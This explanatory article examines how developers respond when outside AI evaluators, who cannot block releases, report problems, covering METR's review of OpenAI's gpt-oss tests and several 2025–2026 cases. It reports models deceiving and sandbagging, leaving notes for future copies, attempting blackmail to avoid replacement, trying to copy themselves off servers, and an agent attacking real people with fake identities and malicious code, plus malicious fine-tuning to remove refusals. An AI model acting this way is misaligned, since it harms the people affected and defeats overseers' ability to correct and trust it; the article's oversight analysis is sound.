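# What happens after an AI evaluator reports concerns but cannot block release

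## What does it mean that an evaluator cannot block a release?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often let outsiders test a model before the public can use it. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, for safeguards that break easily, and increasingly for a tendency to deceive. They report their findings to the company, which then decides whether to release the model, and in most arrangements the testers cannot block the release.

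An evaluation is advisory-only when the evaluator may report and recommend but has no legal or contractual power to stop a release. The evaluator is the outside person or body that tests the model or reviews the company's safety work. The developer is the company that builds the model and decides whether to release it. A finding is what the evaluator reports having observed, such as a model giving usable help with an attack. A recommendation is what the evaluator thinks the developer should do about a finding, and the developer can accept the finding while rejecting the recommendation.

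Evaluators without a veto still have influence, but they need the developer's agreement to get a problem fixed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the British and American government testing institutes have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed.

### From access to release

The developer chooses which evaluators to invite and grants them access. Developers' published safety policies leave them considerable discretion over this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's policy as providing for outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI's as providing for it "when available and feasible". The evaluator usually reaches the model through an API, a connection that lets outside software send the model requests and collect its answers. The evaluator tests a snapshot (developers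 also say "checkpoint"), a version of the model saved during training, which may differ from the version the public later gets.

Some evaluators get more than that. For GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers had early checkpoints, some of the company's own test results and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, so a tester who sees only refusals learns little about what it can do. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, where a tester may catch a model underperforming on purpose. However, Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators, found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user.

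Then comes the testing, usually against a deadline. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) is a government body that tests models, and after about a year of work it described a system of three tiers:

- Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
- If they turn up something worrying, staff spend another week or two probing the model by hand.
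- The most serious cases call for several weeks of expert attacks on the model, and sometimes for studies that compare how well people do a task with and without its help.

A developer about to launch may not have several weeks to spare for an evaluation, so the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes writing and reviewing the experiments, and even drafting the report, before the model arrives. The institute was also considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would be available earlier and similar enough to the one due for release. It said that how similar they need to be was an open scientific question.

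An evaluator's finding may concern a version of a model that is never released, as with Apollo Research's 2025 warning about an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But developers differ in which versions they share. OpenAI said in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

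The evaluator reports privately. Outside testers at OpenAI sign non-disclosure agreements, and the contract excerpts OpenAI has published classify the evaluator's own work product as confidential information. An evaluator who wants to publish must first submit the text for written approval. Publication review is this kind of contractual right to read, redact or approve an evaluator's text before it appears.

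The developer weighs the evaluator's report alongside its internal tests and decides whether to release the model. When it releases a model, it normally publishes a system card (some developers say "model card"), which describes the testing and safeguards and may summarise what outside evaluators found. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports such findings "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decides what is relevant. Brundage and colleagues found that some system cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms and that developers sometimes do not name them at all.

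The process usually ends there. Developers keep updating their models after release, often without giving outsiders access to assess them again. Re-testing, which means running the same evaluation on the changed model, ideally with the same evaluator, is not standard.

### The evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the best-resourced public evaluator to have described itself in detail, lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the US Commerce Department. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for access to unreleased models, in addition to existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (SecureWorld, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments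 by then. The agreements are voluntary, although the words "subject to" in that headline imply otherwise.

The private evaluators are smaller and more specialised. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit, is known for measuring the length of tasks an AI system can complete by itself. Apollo Research, a British organisation, looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aim and hides it from the people in charge. Irregular tests models' hacking skills, and SecureBio tests their knowledge of dangerous biology.

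OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, though some decline. The company states that no payment depends on the result, which addresses the worry that assessors are paid for favorable findings. But private evaluators still depend on the developer's goodwill for access, as Brundage and colleagues point out. An evaluator with no right to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

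### Who decides inside the developer

At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews whether a model's safeguards are strong enough. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can advise approving a launch or asking for more tests or stronger protections. The company's leadership makes the final decision and, according to the *Preparedness Framework*, "can approve or reject these recommendations", with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee. Because the group is also advisory, an outside evaluator who convinces it does not by itself block a release.

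*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy, since changed, under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the safety policy, decided whether to release a model. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and any external feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board would therefore see an outsider's objection, but only after the executives had made their decision.

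Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the trust must now give their approval in one case, when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, meaning how much danger its model adds to what already exists. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also has a section on external review, with rules for choosing reviewers and for their timing and access.

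None of these steps gives an outside evaluator a vote on whether to release a model, and the industry acknowledges this. In *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the large developers, describes outside assessments as a complement to internal safety processes and corporate governance, not a replacement for them.

### UK AISI on its own role

The British institute has said from the beginning that it has no power over releases. Its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ruled out responsibility for "any release decisions". In a February 2024 account of its approach, the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that it "is not a regulator but provides a secondary check" and is "ultimately not responsible for release decisions", which belong to the developers of the systems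 it tests. It offered its feedback without any warranty of accuracy and did not aim to designate any system as "safe".

The institute's reason was that it considered the field too young for an evaluation to certify a model as safe, and it was still trying to define the levels of ability that should trigger action. That is a fair reason not to certify models, but a weaker reason for having no power to halt a launch, since a tester who can't prove a model safe can still be quite sure of having found something dangerous.

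The legal position has not changed since. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined it in November 2026, and *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report, repeats that the institute is not a regulator. The committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when public and company safety assessments differ. It listed ten gaps in British AI safety law, including the lack of a statutory power to obtain models and the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment.

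Without access to a model, the UK AI Security Institute has no findings for anyone to act on or ignore. It cannot require that access, and the events of 2026 tested this limit more visibly than its lack of a veto. In September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. Later that month, news emerged that the White House had asked American developers to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days. After the US reversed its position, as The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), developers could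 again choose whether to share models with the institute.

British ministers have so far kept the voluntary system. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended it but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). By December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had rejected a legal requirement for independent testing, arguing that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

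### Evaluation, audit, inspection, licence

People use these words loosely in debates about AI, sometimes for the same piece of work. The difference that matters here is what each can force a developer to do.

An evaluation does not oblige the developer to do anything. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models or of the organisations that run them. The evaluator works with whatever the developer provides.

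An audit is more systematic. A qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The auditor needs a standard to audit against and deep access to private information. Brundage and colleagues concluded that, at the end of 2025, auditing in their full sense did not yet exist in frontier AI. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires large developers to commission a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the act, but this audit does not assess individual releases.

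Inspectors have a legal right to enter and examine a company, and can turn to the law if it refuses. Charnock and colleagues cite US statutes and regulations that provide for inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The closest equivalent in AI is the embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside the developer with access like an employee's. If the developer refuses them access, they have only the agreement it signed to rely on. One METR researcher spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI after the company's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the investigators could not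 query the model involved.

When evaluation is only advisory, a model is released unless the developer decides to hold it, whereas a licensing system requires an authority's approval first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate" at which a regulator would decide, based on independent tests, whether to authorise deployment. If unsatisfied, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training of the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a similar proposal in July 2026. It called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when harms appear, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research have none of these powers, but the European Commission's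 AI Office does have legal powers over developers.

### Four questions to ask of any finding

An advisory evaluator cannot stop a launch, so the launch is weak evidence of how the developer handled the evaluator's concerns. The model can ship whether the developer fixed the problem, judged it minor or ignored it. Four questions help distinguish these cases.

1. **Did anyone publish the finding?** The evaluator's own full report is better evidence than a developer's two-sentence summary in a system card, and it matters who had the right to edit the text.
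2. **Did the developer answer it?** A developer response is a written answer setting out which findings or recommendations the developer accepts or rejects, and why. Repeating a finding in a system card does not amount to one. In some other fields the recipient of a safety recommendation has a duty to respond, usually by a deadline, though it need not accept the advice.
3. **Did the model or the developer's practice change?** Some findings call for retraining the model. Others concern the safeguards around it, the monitoring of its use, or the developer's own way of testing, and a developer can act on those while leaving the model exactly as it was.
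4. **Did anyone other than the developer check the change?** A re-test by the original evaluator is the clearest case. Without some outside check, the public has the developer's word that the repair worked.

A yes to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A developer can publish a damning finding in full and change nothing, or fix a fault thoroughly without mentioning it. An unannounced fix leaves the same public record as doing nothing, so when that record is empty, an outsider can conclude only that nobody has shown a change.

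## What did OpenAI do with METR's 17 recommendations on gpt-oss?

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, as open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and run the model on their own computers. Before the release, METR and two other outside reviewers recommended improvements to the tests OpenAI used in deciding to release the models. OpenAI published a reply, and METR published its assessment of that reply.

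### Why OpenAI attacked its own model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can later add a filter, ban an abusive customer or withdraw the model, but it loses these options when it publishes the weights. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could retrain the models to get past their refusals, and that it could not then add protections or revoke access. Open-weight models "spread irreversibly", according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, so a developer warned after release cannot fix the copies people already have.

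OpenAI therefore tried to find out before release what an attacker could turn the model into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how they and other OpenAI staff played the attacker, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They further trained a nearly finished gpt-oss-120b, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. They assumed the attacker had skilled staff and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

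They wanted to know whether such an attacker could raise the model's abilities to "High", a level of dangerous capability that OpenAI defines in its Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either biology or hacking.

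### What the reviewers could address

OpenAI asked METR to review its methodology for gpt-oss rather than test the model. In a methodology review, outsiders examine how the developer tests and what it infers from the results. OpenAI later explained that few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure or expertise for worst-case experiments on this scale, so it made more sense for outsiders to check the work than to repeat it. That is a fair argument, but the arrangement left METR dependent on OpenAI's own documents. METR lists an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, an earlier model on which OpenAI had tried the method. The reviewers also had one hour to question the researchers.

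OpenAI also set limits on the recommendations. Each had to concern catastrophic risk and propose either extra evaluations or better elicitation (getting a model to show the most it can do). OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. A weeks-long study of how much the model helps novices would have been hard to fit into that time.

METR gave no view on whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider actors with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrained the model for legitimate work and then published it for others to build on. These limits affect what the acceptance rate shows, because OpenAI had excluded the advice that would have been hardest to accept.

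### Eight or nine out of 17

METR submitted 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. It later compared them with what OpenAI had published and counted eight as implemented:

| Category | Recommended | Implemented | High-urgency items implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | none submitted |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
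| Total | 17 | 8 | 5 of 6 |

OpenAI did much more to strengthen the attack it was already running than to add new tests. METR proposed only one mitigation and considered it a low priority, and OpenAI no longer invited mitigation proposals in its final guidelines.

According to METR, OpenAI counted nine of the recommendations as implemented. Neither organisation explains why METR's count differs, but one recommendation probably accounts for the difference. METR had asked for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI listed this as implemented, while METR rated it only partially addressed and gave no credit for it in the table.

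METR cites the model card for the figure of nine, but readers can't derive it from there because OpenAI pooled the advice of all three reviewers. The other two were SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied AI agents that hack. OpenAI reported that the three submitted 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked high-urgency. These totals conflict with METR's, because subtracting METR's share leaves five recommendations from the other two reviewers, six of them high-urgency, which is impossible. OpenAI may have merged overlapping requests or counted urgency differently. By either organisation's figures, OpenAI acted on about half of the advice and most of what the reviewers considered urgent.

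### What changed in the tests

Several of METR's requests concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. For each question, the model reads a published procedure with a serious error inserted, along with the failed result, and must say how to fix it. METR focused on this test because it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3, an earlier OpenAI model close to the High threshold, had not beaten the expert baseline. If gpt-oss could be trained to pass it, the case for a rating below High would look much weaker.

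METR therefore recommended training the attack version on material more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI did so. Wallace and colleagues had o3 insert errors into laboratory procedures from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them. Of all the changes, this one was perhaps the most likely to overturn OpenAI's conclusion, but the conclusion held because the retrained model still scored below human experts at debugging procedures.

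METR also asked for checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version had overestimated how well models performed, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also built a similar test, TroubleshootingBench, from procedures scientists had used in their own laboratories that were not available online, so that a model could not look up or remember the answer. Every model scored below the experts' 80th percentile of 36.4%.

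METR also asked for plots showing how scores rise when a model gets more computing time or more attempts. It credited OpenAI with providing them for one biology evaluation. The paper also has plots for hacking, and estimates that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional-level challenges. It describes that many attempts as feasible for a well-resourced attacker working offline, but likely to deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

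### The dispute over "High"

METR considered one request unresolved. It had asked OpenAI to say clearly which expert baselines a model would have to exceed to be rated High, and why ProtocolQA was among the tests. OpenAI's published definition of High contains no scores. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes it as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to anyone with a basic relevant technical background, compared with the tools available in 2021.

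OpenAI's results show why the missing numbers matter. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, all the models beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%, but none beat the 80% that experts reached when OpenAI took their most common answer to each question. Whether gpt-oss passes that test therefore depends on which baseline OpenAI uses, and outsiders do not know which it uses or how many such tests a model must pass.

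OpenAI answered the part about ProtocolQA, explaining that the test measured error detection, which its other benchmarks did not. It answered the part about criteria by saying that it decides through "a holistic process" that includes test results, threat models, safeguards "and more". METR raised the criteria again after reading the published paper, and OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

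Pre-registering a threshold means setting it before seeing the results, so that nobody can change it afterwards to suit a launch. Outsiders can rely on that only if someone other than the developer has seen the threshold in advance. METR preferred that developers publish their thresholds and not change them for each new model. Because new benchmarks keep appearing, it also suggested a compromise in which developers could update the thresholds regularly, provided they showed them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the evaluations.

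The case for judging holistically is reasonable. Wallace and colleagues warn that their results are noisy and that most of their tests are harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so a rigid cut-off could mislead in either direction. But this doesn't explain the secrecy, because OpenAI could publish the scores that would normally lead to a High rating and give its reasons when it departs from them.

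A year later OpenAI was still announcing such judgements without scores. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached Critical, the level above High, in hacking. It defined the level in words and cited internal evaluations and expert assessments. It confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* in September 2026. OpenAI used its discretion cautiously here, treating the model as dangerous before it was sure. METR's worry applies more when a developer decides that a model is below a threshold that outsiders cannot see. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

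### What OpenAI declined

OpenAI publicly explained why it turned down three high-urgency recommendations. It did not say which reviewers made them, but they probably came from SecureBio or Kang, because OpenAI lists all six of METR's high-urgency recommendations as implemented.

- **Give the model several tries at everything.** A reviewer wanted OpenAI to apply best-of-N scaffolding, in which the model produces several candidate answers and the best one counts, to all its evaluations. OpenAI replied that it had already run some of these experiments and expected little from repeating the rest.
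- **Drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds.** The reviewer's objection was that the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI agreed that it had limitations but said that removing it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
- **Measure how well an open model fills the gaps left by closed ones.** An attacker might use a stronger closed model for most questions and turn to gpt-oss only when the closed model refuses. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refuse its harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would reveal little about truly malicious tasks.

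The last answer is the weakest. It gives a good reason not to run the comparison on those particular questions but doesn't resolve the reviewer's concern about combining models.

OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had "provided rationales" for the items it did not adopt, and METR confirms that it received reasons for its own items. But OpenAI publicly gave reasons for only these three of the 11 recommendations it did not adopt, so outsiders cannot judge its reasons for the other eight.

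### How far an outsider can trace the case

Most of the important advice is public. METR described its six high-urgency recommendations individually but gave only counts by category for the other 11. OpenAI reviewed this text and had METR edit it in one place. OpenAI's written answer is also public, although incomplete.

The changes on record are to the tests and the paper. Neither organisation reports that the review led to any change in gpt-oss itself, and METR's advice was almost entirely about testing.

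METR checked OpenAI's changes by reading the finished paper, without repeating the fine-tuning or re-running the tests. From the paper, it confirmed that OpenAI had added the new training data, and it disputed OpenAI's claim about the criteria. SecureBio helped test the attack version directly, using its own biology evaluations. It found the model generally stronger than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the leading open-weight model for comparison, and less reliable than o3. Two newer Chinese open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out after SecureBio had finished. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with them itself, with no comparable outside test. It concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and used this as part of its argument for release.

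Outsiders can follow the case this far because METR submitted separate recommendations and ranked them by urgency, so OpenAI could not respond with just general thanks. OpenAI then published enough detail for METR to compare each urgent request with the result, and METR published the comparison. The launch announcement alone would have been little help, because OpenAI wrote there only that "Our methodology was reviewed by external experts".

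OpenAI has not made this way of answering a general rule. The contract excerpts it has published include no duty to respond to recommendations. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) details what evaluators should report, including the number of retries they allow a model, but does not cover how a developer should reply.

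## What have developers done when outside testers reported serious problems?

METR's advice on gpt-oss concerned how OpenAI tested a model. Fixing a fault in the model itself, or in its safeguards, may require more of the developer, such as further training or a later launch. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, public information shows how the developer responded to a warning about such a fault.

### Apollo Research's advice against deploying Claude Opus 4

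Before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of the model for a tendency to deceive and sabotage, in case its own staff had missed something. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost" in an invented situation, then observed whether it would deceive the people in charge.

According to Apollo's own summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and it sometimes maintained the deception when testers questioned it afterwards. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading malware, fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It could also deliberately underperform after reading that a high score would lead to its withdrawal.

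The snapshot schemed so often when deception was useful that Apollo concluded "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe. Its attempts would probably have failed in practice, and it was worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems.

Anthropic accepted the finding. Its staff had seen much the same behaviour, and it called the increase over the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning". It attributed the behaviour "largely but not entirely" to the snapshot obeying harmful system prompts (standing instructions that a business gives a model before a user's conversation begins). While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. It restored the data, but it did not think the omission was the whole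 cause and had to make several other changes to its training.

Anthropic reported that the effect was large. In one set of tests, a typical system prompt told the model to help sell sham medical products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, but the final model complied much less often, at the rate of earlier Claude models.

But Anthropic admitted in the card that it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Based mainly on similar scenarios in its own automated audits, it believed the final model now behaved roughly like other models already in use.

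Critics found it strange to hire an evaluator, receive advice like that and not hire it again for the final version. The card more or less contains a reply: the snapshot had a known defect, and the tests were artificial, with toy company names such as "SocialMedia Co." and no ordinary system prompts. Both points are fair, but neither is much of a reason to skip the re-test. If the defect explained most but not all of the scheming, a second round would have measured the rest. One critic added that glaring faults take up an auditor's time and hide subtler ones, which would make the repaired model the better one to audit. Artificial scenarios can also still support a comparison between two models, and Anthropic itself used them to compare the snapshot with Sonnet 3.7. Repeating tests was also routine at Anthropic, which generally ran its own dangerous-capability evaluations on each snapshot,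 including the release candidates.

Anthropic's own card also reports two results that give some reason to doubt that the final model was in line with its predecessors. The final model would generally continue an attempt to copy itself off Anthropic's servers if it believed one was already under way, because Anthropic had trained against this only very late. In another scenario, the model learned that a more capable system with the same values would replace it, and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model no other way to survive, but earlier models resorted to blackmail less often.

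Anthropic never released the snapshot Apollo had warned about, so in a narrow sense it followed the advice on external deployment. Anthropic did not mention internal use in its reply to Apollo.

### Weaknesses reported by government testers

Developers have responded faster when testers found security flaws. On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that CAISI and UK AISI had found in their products.

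That July, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software for its user. CAISI had early access to the product and kept testing it after release. Under certain circumstances, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker pose as the user on other websites. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI reported them immediately and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Neither company's account gives a time for any other fix.

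UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May, through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. They met about once a week. Under the arrangement, UK AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI probed it again. The work produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to fix the product's engineering, others to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain its filters. OpenAI did not say how many led to each kind of change.

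Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes tested several versions of the filters Anthropic runs alongside its models, before and after deployment. Anthropic listed five groups of weaknesses as examples. It had patched one group, and another had led it to redesign the safeguards rather than fix a single flaw. It was still using the most recent finding to make improvements.

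The best evidence that outside testers confirmed the repairs is secondhand. OpenAI reported UK AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger during the collaboration, and that by the end an attacker would have needed sophisticated techniques and would probably have set off enough warnings to lose the account. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* came out a day after the companies' posts and referred readers to them, without confirming any particular fix. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" and also pointed to the companies' posts. The public record is therefore circular, since UK AISI refers readers to a company post that reports UK AISI's own opinion. Still, UK AISI had tested the strengthened safeguards itself and is unlikely to have referred readers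 to a post it thought was false.

Security flaws suit this kind of handling because a tester can hand over a working attack, the developer can often fix the flaw without retraining the model, and either of them can then try the attack again. The developer also has a strong incentive to fix it. Apollo's finding, by contrast, concerned a model's tendency to deceive, which no developer can fix in a day.

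### OpenAI's own testers and GPT-4o

The expert testers who had doubts about an April 2025 update to GPT-4o worked in OpenAI's own review process, not as outside evaluators. Like outside evaluators, they could raise concerns but could not stop the release.

On April 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something impulsive. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and published a long account on May 2. OpenAI wrote that some of the expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated evaluations and trials with a small number of users had looked good, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the field's term for this kind of flattery. It released the update on the basis of those good results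 and afterwards called that the wrong decision.

The testers reported an impression, whereas Apollo reported a comparison with earlier models. An impression is easy to overrule when the measurements look fine. OpenAI promised to change this by treating behaviour problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative.

The public learned of the testers' unease only from OpenAI, after users had already noticed the problem. Anyone using ChatGPT could tell that the old version was back, but only OpenAI could know whether it would take the next tester's unease more seriously. Outsiders do occasionally get to examine the company's internal processes. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and OpenAI replied publicly that its monitoring now covered more.

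### Claude Mythos 5 in UK AISI's July 2026 test

On July 28, 2026, UK AISI noticed unusual traffic leaving one of its testing systems. It had been running a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

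UK AISI's own choices helped make this possible. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, as it normally did in hacking tests, and it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear unsolvable by the intended route, although Mythos 5 sometimes behaved the same way with the correct instructions. UK AISI reported its own mistakes along with the model's and planned to have METR review the incident independently. It also announced tighter network controls and monitoring that could block an agent's actions during a test.

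On August 4, Anthropic called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents" and said it was investigating, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). At the end of the month, it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which described changes it had made after this incident and three others it had found in its own records. The changes included closer monitoring and requirements that outside partners, including evaluators, must meet before they run unreleased models that lack safeguards against hacking.

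Anthropic gave its full answer on October 23, when it and UK AISI published separate analyses. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic accepted that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs and that its actions had affected real people and organisations.

On the British side, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and studied the model's actions and reasoning. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other developers' models. They recommended that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when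 the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That advice weakens the objection to Apollo's 2025 tests, because an artificial setting is not enough reason to dismiss what a model did in it.

Anthropic had already corrected an explanation of this kind. In July it attributed its three other incidents mainly to operational failures, saying the models had believed the real internet was a simulation. After a closer look, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said. It now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. A developer's first explanation of a finding can be sincere but wrong, which is another reason to re-test a model like Opus 4.

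In the Mythos case, UK AISI did something close to a retest by running newer Claude models through the replayed scenario. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that they attacked less often than Mythos 5 and more often said that they were in a test. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the change, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Outside evaluators rarely publish how a developer's later models behave in the scenario that led to their original finding. The comparison is limited because UK AISI used a simulation instead of the live internet and tested successors, not a repaired Mythos 5.

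Anthropic found a similar decline when it recreated one of its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public code library. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, but it had some evidence that additional alignment training helped. It also acknowledged that its testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it has since added tests for such misalignment, including a hacking task with no legitimate solution.

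Those are Anthropic's own numbers, and UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. A later review can still find problems, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out, but too late to change the safeguards before launch.

By contrast, OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had, in an evaluation that UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* dates to September 28, 2026. UK AISI had published its incident report less than two months earlier, which may not have given OpenAI enough time to change a nearly finished model.

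### The pattern, and the cases nobody published

| Case | Who published the warning | What the developer reported changing | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, with Apollo's summary | Training data and methods | None by launch |
| ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI | Both flaws, within one business day | No published confirmation |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards | OpenAI | Product, enforcement and filters | UK AISI re-tested; OpenAI reported its view |
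| Anthropic's filters | Anthropic | Patches and a redesign | Institutes tested later versions; no published result for any fix |
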